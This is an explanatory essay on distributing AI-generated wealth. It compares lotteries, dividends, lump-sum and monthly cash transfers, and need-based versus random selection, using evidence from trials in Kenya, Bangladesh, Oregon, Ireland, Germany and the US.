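Ordinary lotteries produce so few large winners that most people never live near one. Under the AI lottery, a street of 50 people would have about a 41% chance of at least one $1 million win within ten years (1 − (1 − 1/957)^500). A dividend would give everyone on the street the same $1,045 a year, so neighbors would have no new reason to compare what they own. Some of the harm might be smaller in a national lottery if people saw wins as normal, but they could also resent them more, because every loser would have given up a dividend.

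### What 350,000 new millionaires a year would change

Winners would work less, but total work might not fall much more than it would under the dividend. If the American estimate held for prizes of $1 million, each winning household would earn about $23,000 less a year. Lost earnings would total about $8 billion a year after one draw with 350,000 winners, and about $160 billion a year after twenty annual draws.

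The dividend would reach far more people and have a small effect on each. Golosov and colleagues estimate that households earn about 50 cents less for each extra dollar of unearned income in a year, so $350 billion of dividends would reduce earnings by up to $175 billion a year. Both totals are probably too high, since children and many retired people have no earnings to reduce, and trials of regular cash payments have generally found smaller effects. The prize estimate is also doubtful because 78% of the American households studied had won less than $200,000 before tax. These figures don't favour either scheme on the grounds of work, and the lost work would matter much less if AI were doing most jobs anyway.

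Unless Congress exempted the prizes, taxes would take a much larger share of them than of a $1,045 payment. US law treats lottery winnings as ordinary income in the year a person receives them, and a million dollars in one year falls largely into the highest tax bands. The government could avoid this by paying each prize in yearly instalments, as some lotteries do. Swedish winners who received monthly payments responded in much the same way as those who received a lump sum, so instalments would probably preserve the benefit.

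The evidence is better for smaller prizes. Most of the American winners received tens of thousands of dollars, closer to the $10,000 and $100,000 rows of the earlier table than to the million-dollar one. Smaller prizes would also reach more people. With $100,000 prizes, 3.5 million people would win each year, and their neighbours would have less to envy. Winners might still not escape debt, since prizes of about that size in Florida only delayed bankruptcy.

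## Do regular payments to everyone work better than one large payment?

Studies of lottery winners measure the effects of a large sum, but not whether the same money would do more good in small regular payments. Economists have tested regular payments in trials that choose recipients at random and compare them with similar people who receive little or nothing. In rich countries, these payments have had modest effects on work and mixed effects on well-being. A trial in rural Kenya compared the two approaches directly, and lump sums led to more new businesses than two years of monthly payments worth the same amount.

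Large payments can be made without a lottery. In the Kenyan trial, every adult in certain villages received a lump sum, so the evidence is also relevant to a queue in which everyone eventually receives a grant of about $10,000.

### Monthly payments in rich countries

OpenResearch, a non-profit research group, studied one of the most generous American programmes. From November 2020 to October 2023, 1,000 people in Texas and Illinois received $1,000 a month with no conditions, and a comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Participants were aged 21 to 40 and had an average household income of about $29,900 a year, so the larger payments raised household income by about 40%.

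*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that the payments led people to work somewhat less. Recipients were about 4 percentage points less likely than the comparison group to have a job or be looking for one, and they worked 1 to 2 fewer hours a week. Their partners cut back by about as much. For every dollar a household received, its other income fell by about 29 cents. At that rate, the $350 billion dividend would reduce earnings by about $100 billion a year, well below the $175 billion implied by the study of American lottery winners. But the trial covered only younger adults on low incomes, who received more than eleven times as much per year as the dividend would pay.

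Recipients used most of the extra time for leisure. They did not find better jobs, and the results rule out an average wage gain of more than 60 cents an hour. They became more interested in starting a business but were no more likely to start one. They spent most of the money on everyday goods and services, and smaller amounts on durable goods and education. On balance they saved little, whereas American lottery winners saved most of their prizes.

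Recipients felt better in the first year, but in the second and third years their well-being was no higher than the comparison group's. Stress and mental health followed the same pattern. Recipients also reported more disabilities that limited their work, perhaps because they saw doctors more often and received more diagnoses.

A German trial, the Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen, had better results for well-being. The charity Mein Grundeinkommen, which also raffles basic incomes to the public, paid each recipient €1,200 a month for three years from June 2021. About 140,000 private donors funded the trial, according to DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project*. *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) compared 107 recipients with 1,580 similar people. All were aged 21 to 40 and lived alone, and none was unemployed at the start.

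Recipients were as likely as non-recipients to have a job, but reported working about 1.3 fewer hours a week. Around 3% more of them enrolled in training or education. The government lost roughly €90 per recipient each month in taxes and social insurance, or 7.5% of the payment, although the true loss could be zero. *Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen*, by Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, reports that recipients saved about a third of the money. WU Vienna's *Basic Income* (2026) reports that about 80% of the gains in well-being and in people's sense of freedom to make decisions remained more than a year after the payments ended.

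The German result on employment does not contradict the American one. With only 107 recipients, Bernhard and colleagues could rule out only changes of more than about 5 points in either direction, and employment in the American study fell by about 4. The difference in well-being is harder to explain. The Germans had jobs and no one else to support, and their savings may have kept them secure after the payments stopped.

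Alaska's dividend is closer to an AI dividend because it goes to nearly all residents and has no planned end. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu (2022) compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states and found that the dividend did not change the share of people with a job but raised part-time work by 1.8 percentage points. One possible reason is that residents spend much of the money locally, which creates work for other Alaskans.

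Vivalt and colleagues also describe several smaller American programmes, including Baby's First Years, which pays low-income mothers from soon after a child's birth.

| Programme | Who received the money | Payment | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenResearch | 1,000 adults on low incomes | $1,000 a month for three years | Participation down about 4 points |
| Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen | 107 adults living alone | €1,200 a month for three years | None on employment; slightly shorter hours |
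| Baby's First Years | 400 mothers in four cities | $333 a month for six years | None found |
| Compton Pledge, California | 695 households | About $450 a month for two years | Moderate fall in other income |
| Chelsea Eats, Massachusetts | 1,067 people | $400 a month for nine months | None found |
| One-time payments, 2020–21 | 2,073 people | $500 or $2,000 once | None on employment; small fall in earnings |
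| Alaska's dividend | Nearly all residents | $1,606 in 2019 | None on employment; more part-time work |

Reviews of US pilots disagree about how the payments affect employment. In *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, Corinth and Mayhew (2026) counted at least 122 pilots between 2017 and 2025, which paid $481 million to more than 40,000 people. In the 30 randomised trials with published results on employment, the share of recipients with a job rose by 0.8 percentage points on average. But only four of the 30 paid at least 500 people, and most of the others were too small to detect a change of a few percentage points.

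Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) reports that full-time work rose in nearly 60% of programmes and concludes that cash strengthens employment. The group campaigns for such payments, and its review mixes randomised trials with weaker designs and participants' own accounts. Incomes rose in both the treatment and comparison groups of the OpenResearch trial, so researchers running a pilot without a comparison group could easily have credited the cash for an improvement that would have happened anyway.

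None of these programmes gave some people a large lump sum and others the same amount in instalments. The one-time payments of $500 and $2,000 were too small to show the effect of a five- or six-figure sum. The closest evidence from a rich country comes from Swedish lottery winners, who responded in much the same way whether they received a prize monthly or all at once.

### Monthly cash or a lump sum in Kenya

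GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor people by mobile phone, has paid about 23,000 adults in rural Kenya as part of the largest trial of basic income so far. Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Basic Income*, randomly assigned 295 villages to four groups:

- **Long-term payments.** In 44 villages, every adult receives $0.75 a day, paid monthly, for twelve years.
- **Short-term payments.** In 80 villages, every adult received the same monthly amount for two years.
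- **Lump sum.** In 71 villages, every adult received about $500 in two halves, two months apart. This was worth as much as the two years of payments, after an adjustment for receiving the money sooner.
- **No payments.** The other 100 villages provided the comparison.

The payments began in 2018. Banerjee and colleagues surveyed the villages in late 2019 and early 2020. By then, all three groups had received about the same amount, but only the long-term group expected to receive much more.

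In the long-term villages, the number of non-farm businesses rose by 25%, and their net revenue nearly doubled. Most of the growth was in shops. People did not work less overall, but they shifted from paid work on other people's farms to working for themselves. The lump-sum villages gained at least as much. The short-term villages gained less, and they had fewer businesses than the lump-sum villages, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

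Press reports such as OPB's *It's one of the biggest experiments in fighting global poverty* (2023) concluded that the lump sum had worked best, even compared with twelve years of payments. The evidence on household income supports this well. Income in the lump-sum group rose by about half the comparison group's average income, significantly more than in the long-term group. The lump-sum group also had more businesses than the long-term group, but that difference could be due to chance.

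Banerjee and colleagues explain the results with a model in which some households could run a profitable business but must first pay a large fixed cost, and nobody can borrow. They set the lump sum at $3,000 per household, in dollars adjusted for local prices. If the business costs $2,900 to start, a household with a lump sum starts it at once, and a household with twelve years of payments saves up for it. A household with two years of payments never starts, because the extra income would run out soon after the business opened. If the business costs $1,450, all three households start it immediately. The advantage of a lump sum therefore depends on the price of what people want to buy.

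Recipients of the twelve-year payments also created their own lump sums. Many joined savings groups whose members pay into a common pot and take turns receiving it, like the ten neighbours who pooled their dividends in the earlier example. Their yearly contributions exceeded the comparison group's by about a fifth of the yearly transfer. When an earlier GiveDirectly programme let households choose, they overwhelmingly preferred lump sums to instalments.

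Regular payments did more for mental health. Depression fell in all three groups, but the lump sum reduced it only about half as much as the long-term payments. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that people who had put their money into a business had nothing to fall back on if it failed.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, recipients lost the income they had gained from new businesses, but they still suffered less hunger and depression than people without payments, according to Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2020) in *Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the pandemic*. J-PAL's *The Effects Of A Universal Basic Income In Kenya* reports that the long-term payments had the most durable effects, but that no version fully made up for the income people had lost.

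The Kenyan lump sum was worth about fourteen months of a household's usual income. For an American who earns $50,000 a year, that would be about $60,000, which is between the $10,000 and $100,000 prizes in the earlier table. The trial therefore supports medium-sized grants but provides little evidence about $1 million prizes.

### Neighbours and local prices

Large payments could raise prices if people have more to spend but businesses have no more to sell. The best test is another GiveDirectly programme in western Kenya, which gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households, in three instalments over eight months. Households qualified if they had a thatched roof, as about a third did. In *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022) randomly varied which of 653 villages received money and how many of the surrounding villages did, so they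 could measure effects on people who received nothing.

Each dollar given to households in Kenyan villages raised local economic activity by about $2.50. Eighteen months after the payments began, households that had received nothing were spending 13% more than similar households elsewhere, mainly because they earned more in wages. Prices rose by 0.1% on average, and by less than 1% when the payments were at their largest. But neighbours of Canadian lottery winners borrowed more and went bankrupt more often. The difference may be that a third of the households in each Kenyan village received money and spent it locally, while a single lottery winner adds little to the neighbours' incomes.

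Egger and colleagues think that prices stayed low because many businesses had spare capacity. The average business outside farming had fewer than two customers an hour, and a mill owner who spends most of the day waiting for customers can grind more grain without buying a second mill. If so, the grain mill in the earlier example may be a poorer investment than it looked, because a lottery winner who opened one in such a village might mostly take customers from the existing mill.

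*Slackness, Openness, and the Anatomy of Cash Transfer Multipliers* (Kim and VanVuren, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with an economic model of Malawi. When cash arrives in a village, some people leave farming to open shops. The number of customers depends on how much people spend, not on how many shops there are, so the new shopkeepers partly compete for the same sales while farm output falls. The model predicts that each dollar would add $1.10 to $1.50 to output, less than in Kenya, and that payments large enough to use up the spare capacity could push up prices.

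Kim and VanVuren then compare ways of dividing a fixed budget. Large payments concentrated in one village produce slightly more output, but spreading the money as widely as possible raises well-being the most, because an extra dollar matters more to someone who has little. Businesses in the model need labour and materials but no expensive equipment, so the model leaves out the threshold effect, which is the main argument for larger grants.

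### A cow and a cart in Bangladesh

A poverty trap is a threshold effect that keeps families poor. *Why Do People Stay Poor?* (Balboni, Bandiera and colleagues, 2022) tests for one among very poor women in rural Bangladesh.

The development organisation BRAC offered the women a choice of assets worth about $490, adjusted for local prices, along with training and a temporary allowance. Nine in ten chose a cow. BRAC started in 20 randomly chosen areas in 2007 and reached 20 others later, so the later areas served as a comparison group. Balboni and colleagues followed about 6,000 poor households until 2018.

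Before the programme, households in these villages tended to own either almost nothing, around $15 of productive assets, or a great deal, around $35,000. Hardly anyone was in between. The cows moved more than 3,000 households into this gap, and Balboni and colleagues tracked them from there:

1. They added up what each household owned immediately after the transfer, including the cow.
2. They compared this with what the household owned four years later.
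3. Households that had started below a certain level had mostly lost assets, and those above it had mostly gained.
4. The level at which losses turned into gains was about $504, slightly more than the price of a typical cow.

Every household received assets of about the same value, so the difference came from the little each already had. A cow may be of limited use to a family that cannot get milk to market, but a family that also owns or can afford a cart may be able to build a business. Over eleven years the two groups moved further apart. Compared with households below the threshold, those above it bought land, took up better work and spent more.

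The families above the threshold might have been more capable to begin with. To check this, Balboni and colleagues looked at households in areas still waiting for the programme. Families there with slightly more assets were more likely to lose some of them, so a small head start did not predict growth without the cow. The researchers also estimate that 90% of the poor women would do best by specialising in livestock if they had the wealth of richer neighbours, but only 1% specialised in it before the programme.

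Karlan, Raswan and Udry (2026) dispute the finding in *The Sisyphean Pursuit of Evidence for Poverty Traps*, arguing that the data do not establish a threshold. They object to the use of logarithms, which magnify small changes among families who own very little. They also argue that households above and below the supposed threshold may have lived in different places, so local conditions could explain why their wealth diverged. In long-running surveys from Bangladesh and Ghana, they found no level of wealth from which families diverged. They accept that thresholds exist for some households, but doubt that anyone will find a single one for a broad population.

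Balboni and colleagues replied in a note of May 2026 that the important task is to identify which people are trapped in poverty. David McKenzie, who co-wrote a 2014 review of research on poverty traps, writes on the World Bank's Development Impact blog that the closest earlier examples came from remote parts of Ethiopia and Kenya, where people lived by herding cattle and could not borrow. That is a narrow set of circumstances. The Georgia land lottery is also a reason for caution, because eighteen years later its poorest winners were as poor as the poorest losers.

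### Few large grants or many small ones

Suppose a charity has $9,800 for 100 households that own almost nothing, and a cow costs $490. It can give each household $98 or buy a cow for each of 20 households. If Balboni and colleagues are right, the $98 would pay for food and other needs but would not change anyone's work for long, while the cows would give some families a permanently better livelihood. This is the strongest argument for concentrating the money, and a lottery is one way to choose the 20 households.

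The best size for such a grant is still about equal to the threshold, and BRAC's may have been slightly too small. A family that owned nothing and received a $490 cow was still below the $504 threshold. A $550 grant would have taken even that family past it, but the same budget would have reached about 11% fewer households.

Larger grants do not always have lasting effects. In Uganda, young people who received about $375 each earned more for up to four years, but the gains had largely faded after nine, according to GiveDirectly's *What we know so far about the long-term impacts of cash* (2026). During the pandemic, twelve years after the grant, men who had received it were better able than others to keep their jobs and income. GiveDirectly also reports that households in its Kenyan programme of $1,000 grants were still spending about 12% more than similar households up to seven years later,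 but these results are early and the charity raises money for such grants.

Thresholds matter mainly to poor people who cannot borrow, and there is much less evidence of them in rich countries. OpenResearch's recipients received $36,000 over three years but started no more businesses than the comparison group. In Sweden, winning a large lottery prize reduced self-employment. A lump sum might still help an American pay for a degree or move to a city with better jobs, but the monthly trials were not designed to test this.

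The cost is also much lower in poor countries. The $350 billion in the example would provide about $440 for each of the roughly 800 million people in extreme poverty, including children, which is close to the $500 each adult received in the Kenyan trial. If the aim were to lift the poorest people past a threshold, one year's money would cover most of the cost, and a lottery would be needed only to decide who gets paid first.

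### What would change with an AI dividend

Trials are good at isolating the effect of extra money on a few people. An AI dividend would pay everyone, permanently, with money that someone in the same economy had given up, and each of these differences affects the results.

Donors from outside the area paid for the Kenyan programmes, so the villages gained customers without losing any income. A national dividend moves money from some residents to others. Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026) points out that if progressive income taxes pay for a basic income, only people with low incomes come out ahead. With a flat 2% income tax, someone who earns $52,250 would pay $1,045 and get the same amount back. The Sanders bill would take shares from companies, so wealthy shareholders would bear most of the cost. Poor towns could still gain customers from the dividend,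 as the Kenyan villages did, but the dividend would not create $2.50 of extra economic activity per dollar across the whole country.

Payments may also affect prices differently in a rich country than in rural Kenya. Businesses may have less spare capacity, and the supply of some things, such as housing in popular cities, grows slowly. AI could make many goods cheaper to produce, but it would not create more land. If everyone received a payment at the same time, landlords might capture part of it by raising rents. Lump sums of $10,000 would push up house and car prices more than monthly payments would, because people tend to buy those things with large sums.

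People may respond differently to a payment they expect to last. Someone who knows that $1,000 a month will stop after three years has a good reason to keep a job. The German recipients were also too few to change wages or working hours for anyone else, as Bernhard and colleagues acknowledge. Alaska's dividend avoids both problems and had no measurable effect on total employment, but it is too small to live on, and no one has tested a lifelong payment that is large enough.

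The trials also took place while most people could find work. If AI were pushing wages down, a 4-point fall in the share of people looking for work would matter much less, and might even help those who still wanted a job. The gains from lump sums could also shrink. Most of the new businesses in Kenya were shops, and in a town where many people had lost their wages, a new shop would depend heavily on what its customers received from the dividend.

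A regular payment has one clear advantage in such an economy because it arrives in whatever year a person loses their income, while prizes arrive at random. Ten years into the lottery with $100,000 prizes, only about 10% of the workers then losing their jobs would have won. A dividend would reach all of them, but $1,045 a year would replace only about 2% of a $50,000 salary. To protect workers from a large fall in wages, the dividend would have to grow with the AI economy or come with extra help for people who lost their jobs.

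## When money cannot reach everyone, should recipients be drawn by lot or chosen by need?

Public bodies most often use lotteries when a programme cannot fund everyone who qualifies. An early AI fund could easily face this shortage. The 5% stake that OpenAI reportedly offered the US government would yield about $2.1 billion a year under the Sanders bill's payout rule. Divided among the roughly 800 million people in extreme poverty, that is less than $3 each. Grants of $500, about what each adult received in the Kenyan trial, would reach 4.2 million people, or one in 190 of them. The fund would have to choose who received the grants, and the usual alternative to a lottery is to look for the people in greatest need.

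### How programmes find the poor

In rich countries, a means test usually compares a person's income with a limit, and officials can check the figure against tax records. Hanna and Olken (2018), in *Universal Basic Incomes versus Targeted Transfers*, point out that poorer countries lack such records for most people. In Indonesia 87.5% of workers earn too little to pay income tax, and in Peru 79% do. Governments there often use a proxy means test, which estimates how poor a household is from things a visitor can see:

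1. Researchers survey a sample of households about their spending and about visible assets, such as a refrigerator or the material of the roof. The survey does not affect anyone's benefits, so people have little reason to lie.
2. Statisticians calculate how well each asset predicts spending.
3. Officials visit millions of homes and record the same assets.
4. A formula predicts each household's spending, and the programme pays every household below a cut-off.

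Hanna and Olken rebuilt these formulas from survey data, using 82 indicators for Indonesia and 72 for Peru, and tested them on households they had set aside. The formulas explained between 53% and 66% of the variation in spending. To reach 80% of eligible households, the programmes would also have had to pay 22% to 31% of ineligible ones.

In a village of 100 households, 30 of them poor, a test this accurate would select 24 of the poor households and 15 to 22 of the others. If the village drew lots for the same number of places, only 12 to 14 poor households would win, so the test would reach nearly twice as many. The gap may be smaller in practice because officials repeat these surveys only every few years, and people's circumstances change in between.

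A village can also hold a meeting to decide who is poorest. Hanna, Olken and their colleagues tried this in Indonesia. The meetings were only slightly worse than the formula at finding households with low spending, and better at finding households that considered themselves poor. Villagers strongly preferred the meetings, and the researchers found no sign that powerful families had diverted the money to themselves. But a meeting cannot compare one village with another, so a national or global fund would need another way to divide its budget between places.

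Another method is to make people apply. In a second Indonesian experiment, households had to spend about three hours applying in person instead of waiting for an official to visit. The people chosen were about 20% poorer than under automatic enrolment, mainly because better-off households expected to fail the test and did not apply. A complicated form can have the opposite effect by discouraging people who read poorly.

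### Whether the poorest gain the most

All these methods try to find the poorest households, but a grant may do more for a family that is slightly better off. In Bangladesh, families who already owned a little before BRAC gave them a cow seem to have gained more from it than those who owned almost nothing, though Karlan and colleagues dispute this.

Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) studied this question in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*. According to the plan they published in advance, *GE Effects of Cash Transfers* (2017), their data came from GiveDirectly's cash grants in Kenya. Because the programme chose villages at random to receive money, the researchers could use machine learning to predict from a household's observable characteristics how poor it would be without a grant and how much a grant would change its situation.

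Haushofer and colleagues found that choosing households only by poverty was unattractive in this setting unless the fund put extreme weight on helping the very poorest. A fund without good data could easily misjudge this. In the working paper, they warned that simpler statistical methods could lead to different conclusions.

The study covers one programme in one country. It concerns how much good the money does, so someone who thinks the poorest have the strongest claim to AI wealth could accept all its findings and still want to pay them first. But the study weakens the assumption that the people a poverty test selects are also those whom cash would help most.

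### Oregon's Medicaid lottery

Medicaid is the public health insurance programme for Americans on low incomes. In 2008, Oregon had enough money to add 10,000 adults to a part of its programme that it had closed to new members four years earlier. The state considered a draw the fairest method that federal rules allowed, according to the NBER's *Oregon Health Insurance Experiment*. Finkelstein, Taubman and colleagues (2012), in *The Oregon Health Insurance Experiment*, describe how it worked:

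1. For five weeks anyone could join the list by phone, post, fax, internet or in person. The state did not check whether they qualified. It registered 89,824 people.
2. In eight draws between March and September, the state selected 35,169 people, or about 39% of the list.
3. Winners had 45 days to apply for themselves and their households. They had to show, among other things, that their income was below the poverty line, which was $10,400 a year for a single person.
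4. About 60% of winners sent back the forms, and about half of those turned out not to qualify, mostly because they earned too much. Around 30% of the winners enrolled, which roughly filled the 10,000 places.

Because Oregon drew names before checking who qualified, it had to check applications from about 21,000 people instead of 90,000. But it also had to draw about three and a half names for every place, and many people who thought they had won got no insurance. The 40% of people drawn who never returned the forms probably included some who qualified and needed the insurance.

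After about a year, Finkelstein and colleagues found that insurance had made people 35% more likely to have an outpatient visit, 30% more likely to be admitted to hospital and 25% less likely to have an unpaid medical bill sent to a debt collector. It had also led them to report better health and more happiness. About two-thirds of the improvement in self-reported health appeared soon after the draw, before winners were using any more care, so some of it may have been relief at being insured. The Lund Report wrote that researchers carried out more than 12,000 interviews and health examinations two years after the draw. They found improvements in mental health and finances, but no measurable improvement in physical health.

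Finkelstein told the American Society of Health Economists that Oregon later offered Medicaid to people who had lost the draw. Losing meant waiting about two years, but the state had not promised at the start to make a later offer, and the draw did not depend on how ill anyone was.

### Ireland's Basic Income for the Arts

*Update on Ireland's Basic Income for the Arts* (Baker, 2026) reports that Ireland paid €325 a week to 2,000 randomly selected artists and arts workers from August 2022 to February 2026. There were 8,209 eligible applicants (Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, 2023), so each had about a one in four chance of being selected. A comparison group of about 1,000 people who had missed out received a small payment for answering the same surveys as the recipients.

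After two years, recipients were spending 11 more hours a week on their creative work and were less likely to be anxious or depressed, according to RTÉ's *How Basic Income for the Arts scheme is a win for all*. Their monthly income from the arts rose by more than €500, while their other earnings fell by about €280. The Irish Government reported a return of €1.39 for every euro spent in *Basic Income for the Arts pilot produced over €100 million*. Nearly €80 million of the €100 million in benefits is the monetary value analysts assigned to recipients' improved well-being. Without it, the return would be about 28 cents per euro.

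The government held a public consultation before making the scheme permanent, and 97% of responses supported keeping it. Only 14% wanted to keep the random draw, while 47% preferred to choose recipients by economic need and 37.5% by merit or track record. The government kept the draw but tightened the conditions for entering it.

The Irish Government's *Basic Income for the Arts Scheme 2026-2029 Guidelines for Application* requires most applicants to supply three proofs of professional work, such as a grant, a published credit or membership of an artists' association. They must also complete a survey of up to 70 questions. The department draws 2,000 names from those who qualify and reserves up to 100 places for recent graduates. Winners all receive €325 a week for three years, undergo yearly audits and cannot enter the next round.

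More than 10,000 people applied, but the government had selected only 1,247 by early December 2026, according to Baker. It had ruled an undisclosed number ineligible, and 166 of them had appealed. It had denied 150 of those appeals and was holding back the remaining places until it decided the other 16. The scheme was announced in February, but the first 780 artists were not cleared until mid-October, according to Loughlin (2026), *Rollout of Basic Income for arts Scheme described as a 'shambles'*. Rejected applicants called the process "maddening", according to The Irish Times' *Some artists will wait until 2027 for basic income funding* (2026).

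Most of these complaints are about the eligibility test, since a computer can draw 2,000 names in a moment. But Joe Cooney, a member of parliament for Clare, worried that random selection itself might disadvantage artists in rural counties (Flynn 2026, *Cooney presses Minister on protecting Clare's creative community*). The government could prevent an unlucky result by holding a separate draw in each county, with places in proportion to the number of eligible applicants, which would keep everyone's odds about the same.

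### Raffled basic incomes in Germany

Mein Grundeinkommen, the charity behind the German trial in the previous section, raffles incomes without any test. Since 2014 it has used donations to pay winners €1,000 a month for a year. People register with an email address and a nickname, confirm their entry in each raffle, receive a number and watch the draw on a livestream. Entry is free and open to people of any nationality and any income. Children under 14 can enter through a parent's account.

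By the charity's count, 3.8 million people have signed up and more than 1,500 have won. At €12,000 each, 1,500 prizes would cost €18 million, or less than €5 for each person signed up, which is too little to change anyone's life. The charity's main aim is to let people experience and discuss a basic income. A draw serves that aim well, but it may give €12,000 to someone who is already rich.

In 2023 the charity added another prize, worth up to €1,200 a month for three years. It draws the winners by lot and bases the amount on each winner's income, so the payment takes some account of need. The draw stays simple and open, and the charity has to check only the winners' incomes.

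### Costs, stigma and errors

In large programmes, lotteries and universal payments save little money by not testing people, though advocates often cite this saving. Hanna and Olken calculate that finding the poor adds about 0.8% to the yearly cost of the payments in Indonesia and 1.7% in Peru. A lottery also needs a reliable list of people with no duplicates, which most poor countries lack. Testing can be a heavier burden in smaller schemes, as in Ireland, where it caused months of delay.

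Avoiding stigma is a better argument for a draw. Some people who qualify for benefits never claim them because they feel ashamed, do not know about the programme or find the application too hard. Winning a raffle that anyone can enter reveals nothing about a person's income. This advantage disappears if only poor people may enter. Ireland publishes the names of its recipients anyway.

A test also gives people a reason to look poor. In Colombia, as the formula became known, suspiciously many households reported assets that put them just below the cut-off. Governments respond by keeping their formulas secret and changing them every few years, so a rejected family cannot check whether the decision was right. A uniform lottery has a rule that anyone can understand, and hiding assets would not improve anyone's odds. False identities are a problem for both lotteries and tests.

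Both methods treat similar people differently. Hanna and Olken compared each household with others at nearly the same level of spending. In mid-sized programmes, the formula used to judge need gave them different results about 20% of the time in Peru and 30% in Indonesia. With a uniform lottery that paid 40% of households, any two households would get different results about 48% of the time. The lottery does worse on this measure, but the measure counts only results. Defenders of the lottery would reply that it gives both households the same chance, while a family that the formula wrongly rejects has no chance of being paid.

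### Learning from the people who missed out

When a programme pays the poorest, its recipients already differ from everyone else, so researchers cannot easily tell what the money changed. They can compare households just above and just below the cut-off, but that reveals little about the very poorest. A draw creates a comparison group, which is why Bohmann, Fiedler and Kasy could attribute the German recipients' better mental health to the payments. The comparison is imperfect because people who lose may be disappointed, which would make the winners look better off by contrast.

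The information from a lottery may be valuable to a new AI fund. The fund could choose its first recipients at random from a broad group, measure who gained most, and use the results to decide whom to pay as its budget grew. Haushofer and colleagues could study who gained most from cash only because the Kenyan programme had left out some villages at random.

### Combining a test with a draw

The simplest way to combine the two methods is to test applicants and then hold a lottery among those who pass, as Ireland does. This keeps money from going to people who clearly don't need it, and officials don't have to rank thousands of similar applicants. But anyone the test wrongly rejects has no chance of receiving money.

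The fund could use a weighted lottery, in which a household's score sets its odds, instead of a cut-off. A family that looked slightly too rich would then still have, say, a 30% chance of receiving money. Hanna and Olken note that an imperfect test already works like a lottery whose odds fall as income rises, though nobody publishes the odds.

Gradual odds also reduce the incentive to look poor. Suppose the payment is $300 a year, and the chance of getting it falls evenly from 60% for a household on $1,000 to 20% for one on $3,000. Each extra $100 of income then lowers the chance by two percentage points, which costs the household $6 on average, like a 6% tax. With an exact cut-off, a household just below it could lose the whole $300 by earning one more dollar. But under gradual odds some of the poorest households would lose to better-off ones, which is Hooker's objection to weighted lotteries.

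Ireland could also use the draw only to set the order in which artists are paid. Its rule that winners must sit out the next round helps others get a turn but does not guarantee one. Suppose that 8,200 artists remained eligible and applied to every three-year round they could. After four rounds, about 24% of them, or more than 1,900 people, would still have received nothing, while others would have won twice. If the government drew a numbered list once and worked through it, the same money would reach 8,000 of them over the same twelve years. Those near the end of the list would wait a long time, and some would have given up art by then, but everyone would know when to expect the money.

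### When a smaller payment to everyone is better

A fund that cannot give everyone a large payment could give everyone a small one. Suppose it has $4,000 for the village of 100 households. The 30 poor households live on $1,000 a year each and the other 70 on $4,000. A test about as accurate as those in Indonesia and Peru selects 24 poor households and 16 others. If people spend the money within a year, the options compare as follows on the logarithmic measure of well-being used earlier.

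| How the fund spends $4,000 | Who receives it | Total gain in well-being |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect test, shared equally | 30 poor households get $133 each | 3.75 |
| The imperfect test, shared equally | 24 poor and 16 other households get $100 each | 2.68 |
| The imperfect test, then a draw | 10 households get $400 each, on average 6 of them poor | 2.40 |
| An equal payment | All 100 households get $40 each | 1.87 |
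| A draw open to everyone | 10 households get $400 each, on average 3 of them poor | 1.68 |

Sharing the money equally within a group again does better than holding a draw within it, but choosing the group with a reasonably good test matters more. Even a draw among the households that pass the test does better than an equal payment to everyone. The equal payment does better than sharing the money among the 40 households that pass only if fewer than 13 of them are poor, and 40 households picked at random would include 12 poor ones on average. In Hanna and Olken's much more detailed simulations, narrow targeting also does better than universal payments in both countries.

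The ranking can change when a large grant buys something that smaller payments cannot. If a $400 grant bought an asset that let a household spend an extra $100 a year for ten years, the open draw would be worth about 4.6 units and the draw after a test about 6.7. Both are higher than the value of a perfect test with $133 payments spent on everyday needs. This example assumes a very good return on the $400, and neighbours could get some of that return by pooling smaller payments.

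Small equal payments have other advantages not shown in the table. They reach everyone, whereas the test leaves six poor households with nothing. Hanna and Olken point out that voters may also support a larger budget when everyone receives something. In rich countries, the government can pay everyone and still direct most of the benefit to the poor by taking the payment back from well-off people through income tax, but this isn't possible where four-fifths of workers pay no income tax.

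In the Irish pilot, paying €325 a week to all 8,209 eligible applicants would have cost about €139 million a year. Giving all of them an equal share of the money that went to the 2,000 winners would have come to about €79 a week each. Nobody tested whether €79 would have given artists a quarter of the extra creative time that €325 did, or almost none. RTÉ reports that artists could not get by on the €325 alone, so even the winners could not give up other work. That weakens the case for concentrating the money, since a smaller payment might have helped in the same way, only less, and reached every eligible artist.

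## Should shares in AI firms, or parts of space, be given out by lot?

Company shares are the most obvious prize for a lottery that gives out assets instead of cash. The closest thing to a worked-out plan for sharing AI gains with lottery tickets includes a much stranger prize, the right to use the matter and energy of other stars.

### AI 2040's tickets to space

The plan appears in the Epilogue of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* scenario and in a supplement, "Space Governance Plan", listed there as speculative analysis. In the scenario, superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) arrives in 2040. Probes could then start to settle other star systems, and someone has to decide who owns what they reach.

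In *AI 2040 Plan A*, everyone receives tickets to resources in space, which they can keep or sell for assets on Earth. A commenter on the Alignment Forum, a website about AI safety research, estimated each person's expected allocation at about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe. According to Astral Codex Ten, auctions determine who gets how many galaxies. The supplement also raises the option of releasing space in stages, with 10% now, 10% in a century and 10% in a millennium. The epilogue sets aside 10% for people who behaved altruistically.

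Everyone starts with the same prospects, as in a uniform lottery, but selling and bidding can change those prospects long before anyone reaches a galaxy.

AI Futures Project gives a practical reason for settling the division in advance. If people expected bargaining power to decide it, they would spend the most dangerous years competing for that power instead of cooperating to reduce the risks from AI. Guaranteeing everyone a share makes coming second less disastrous.

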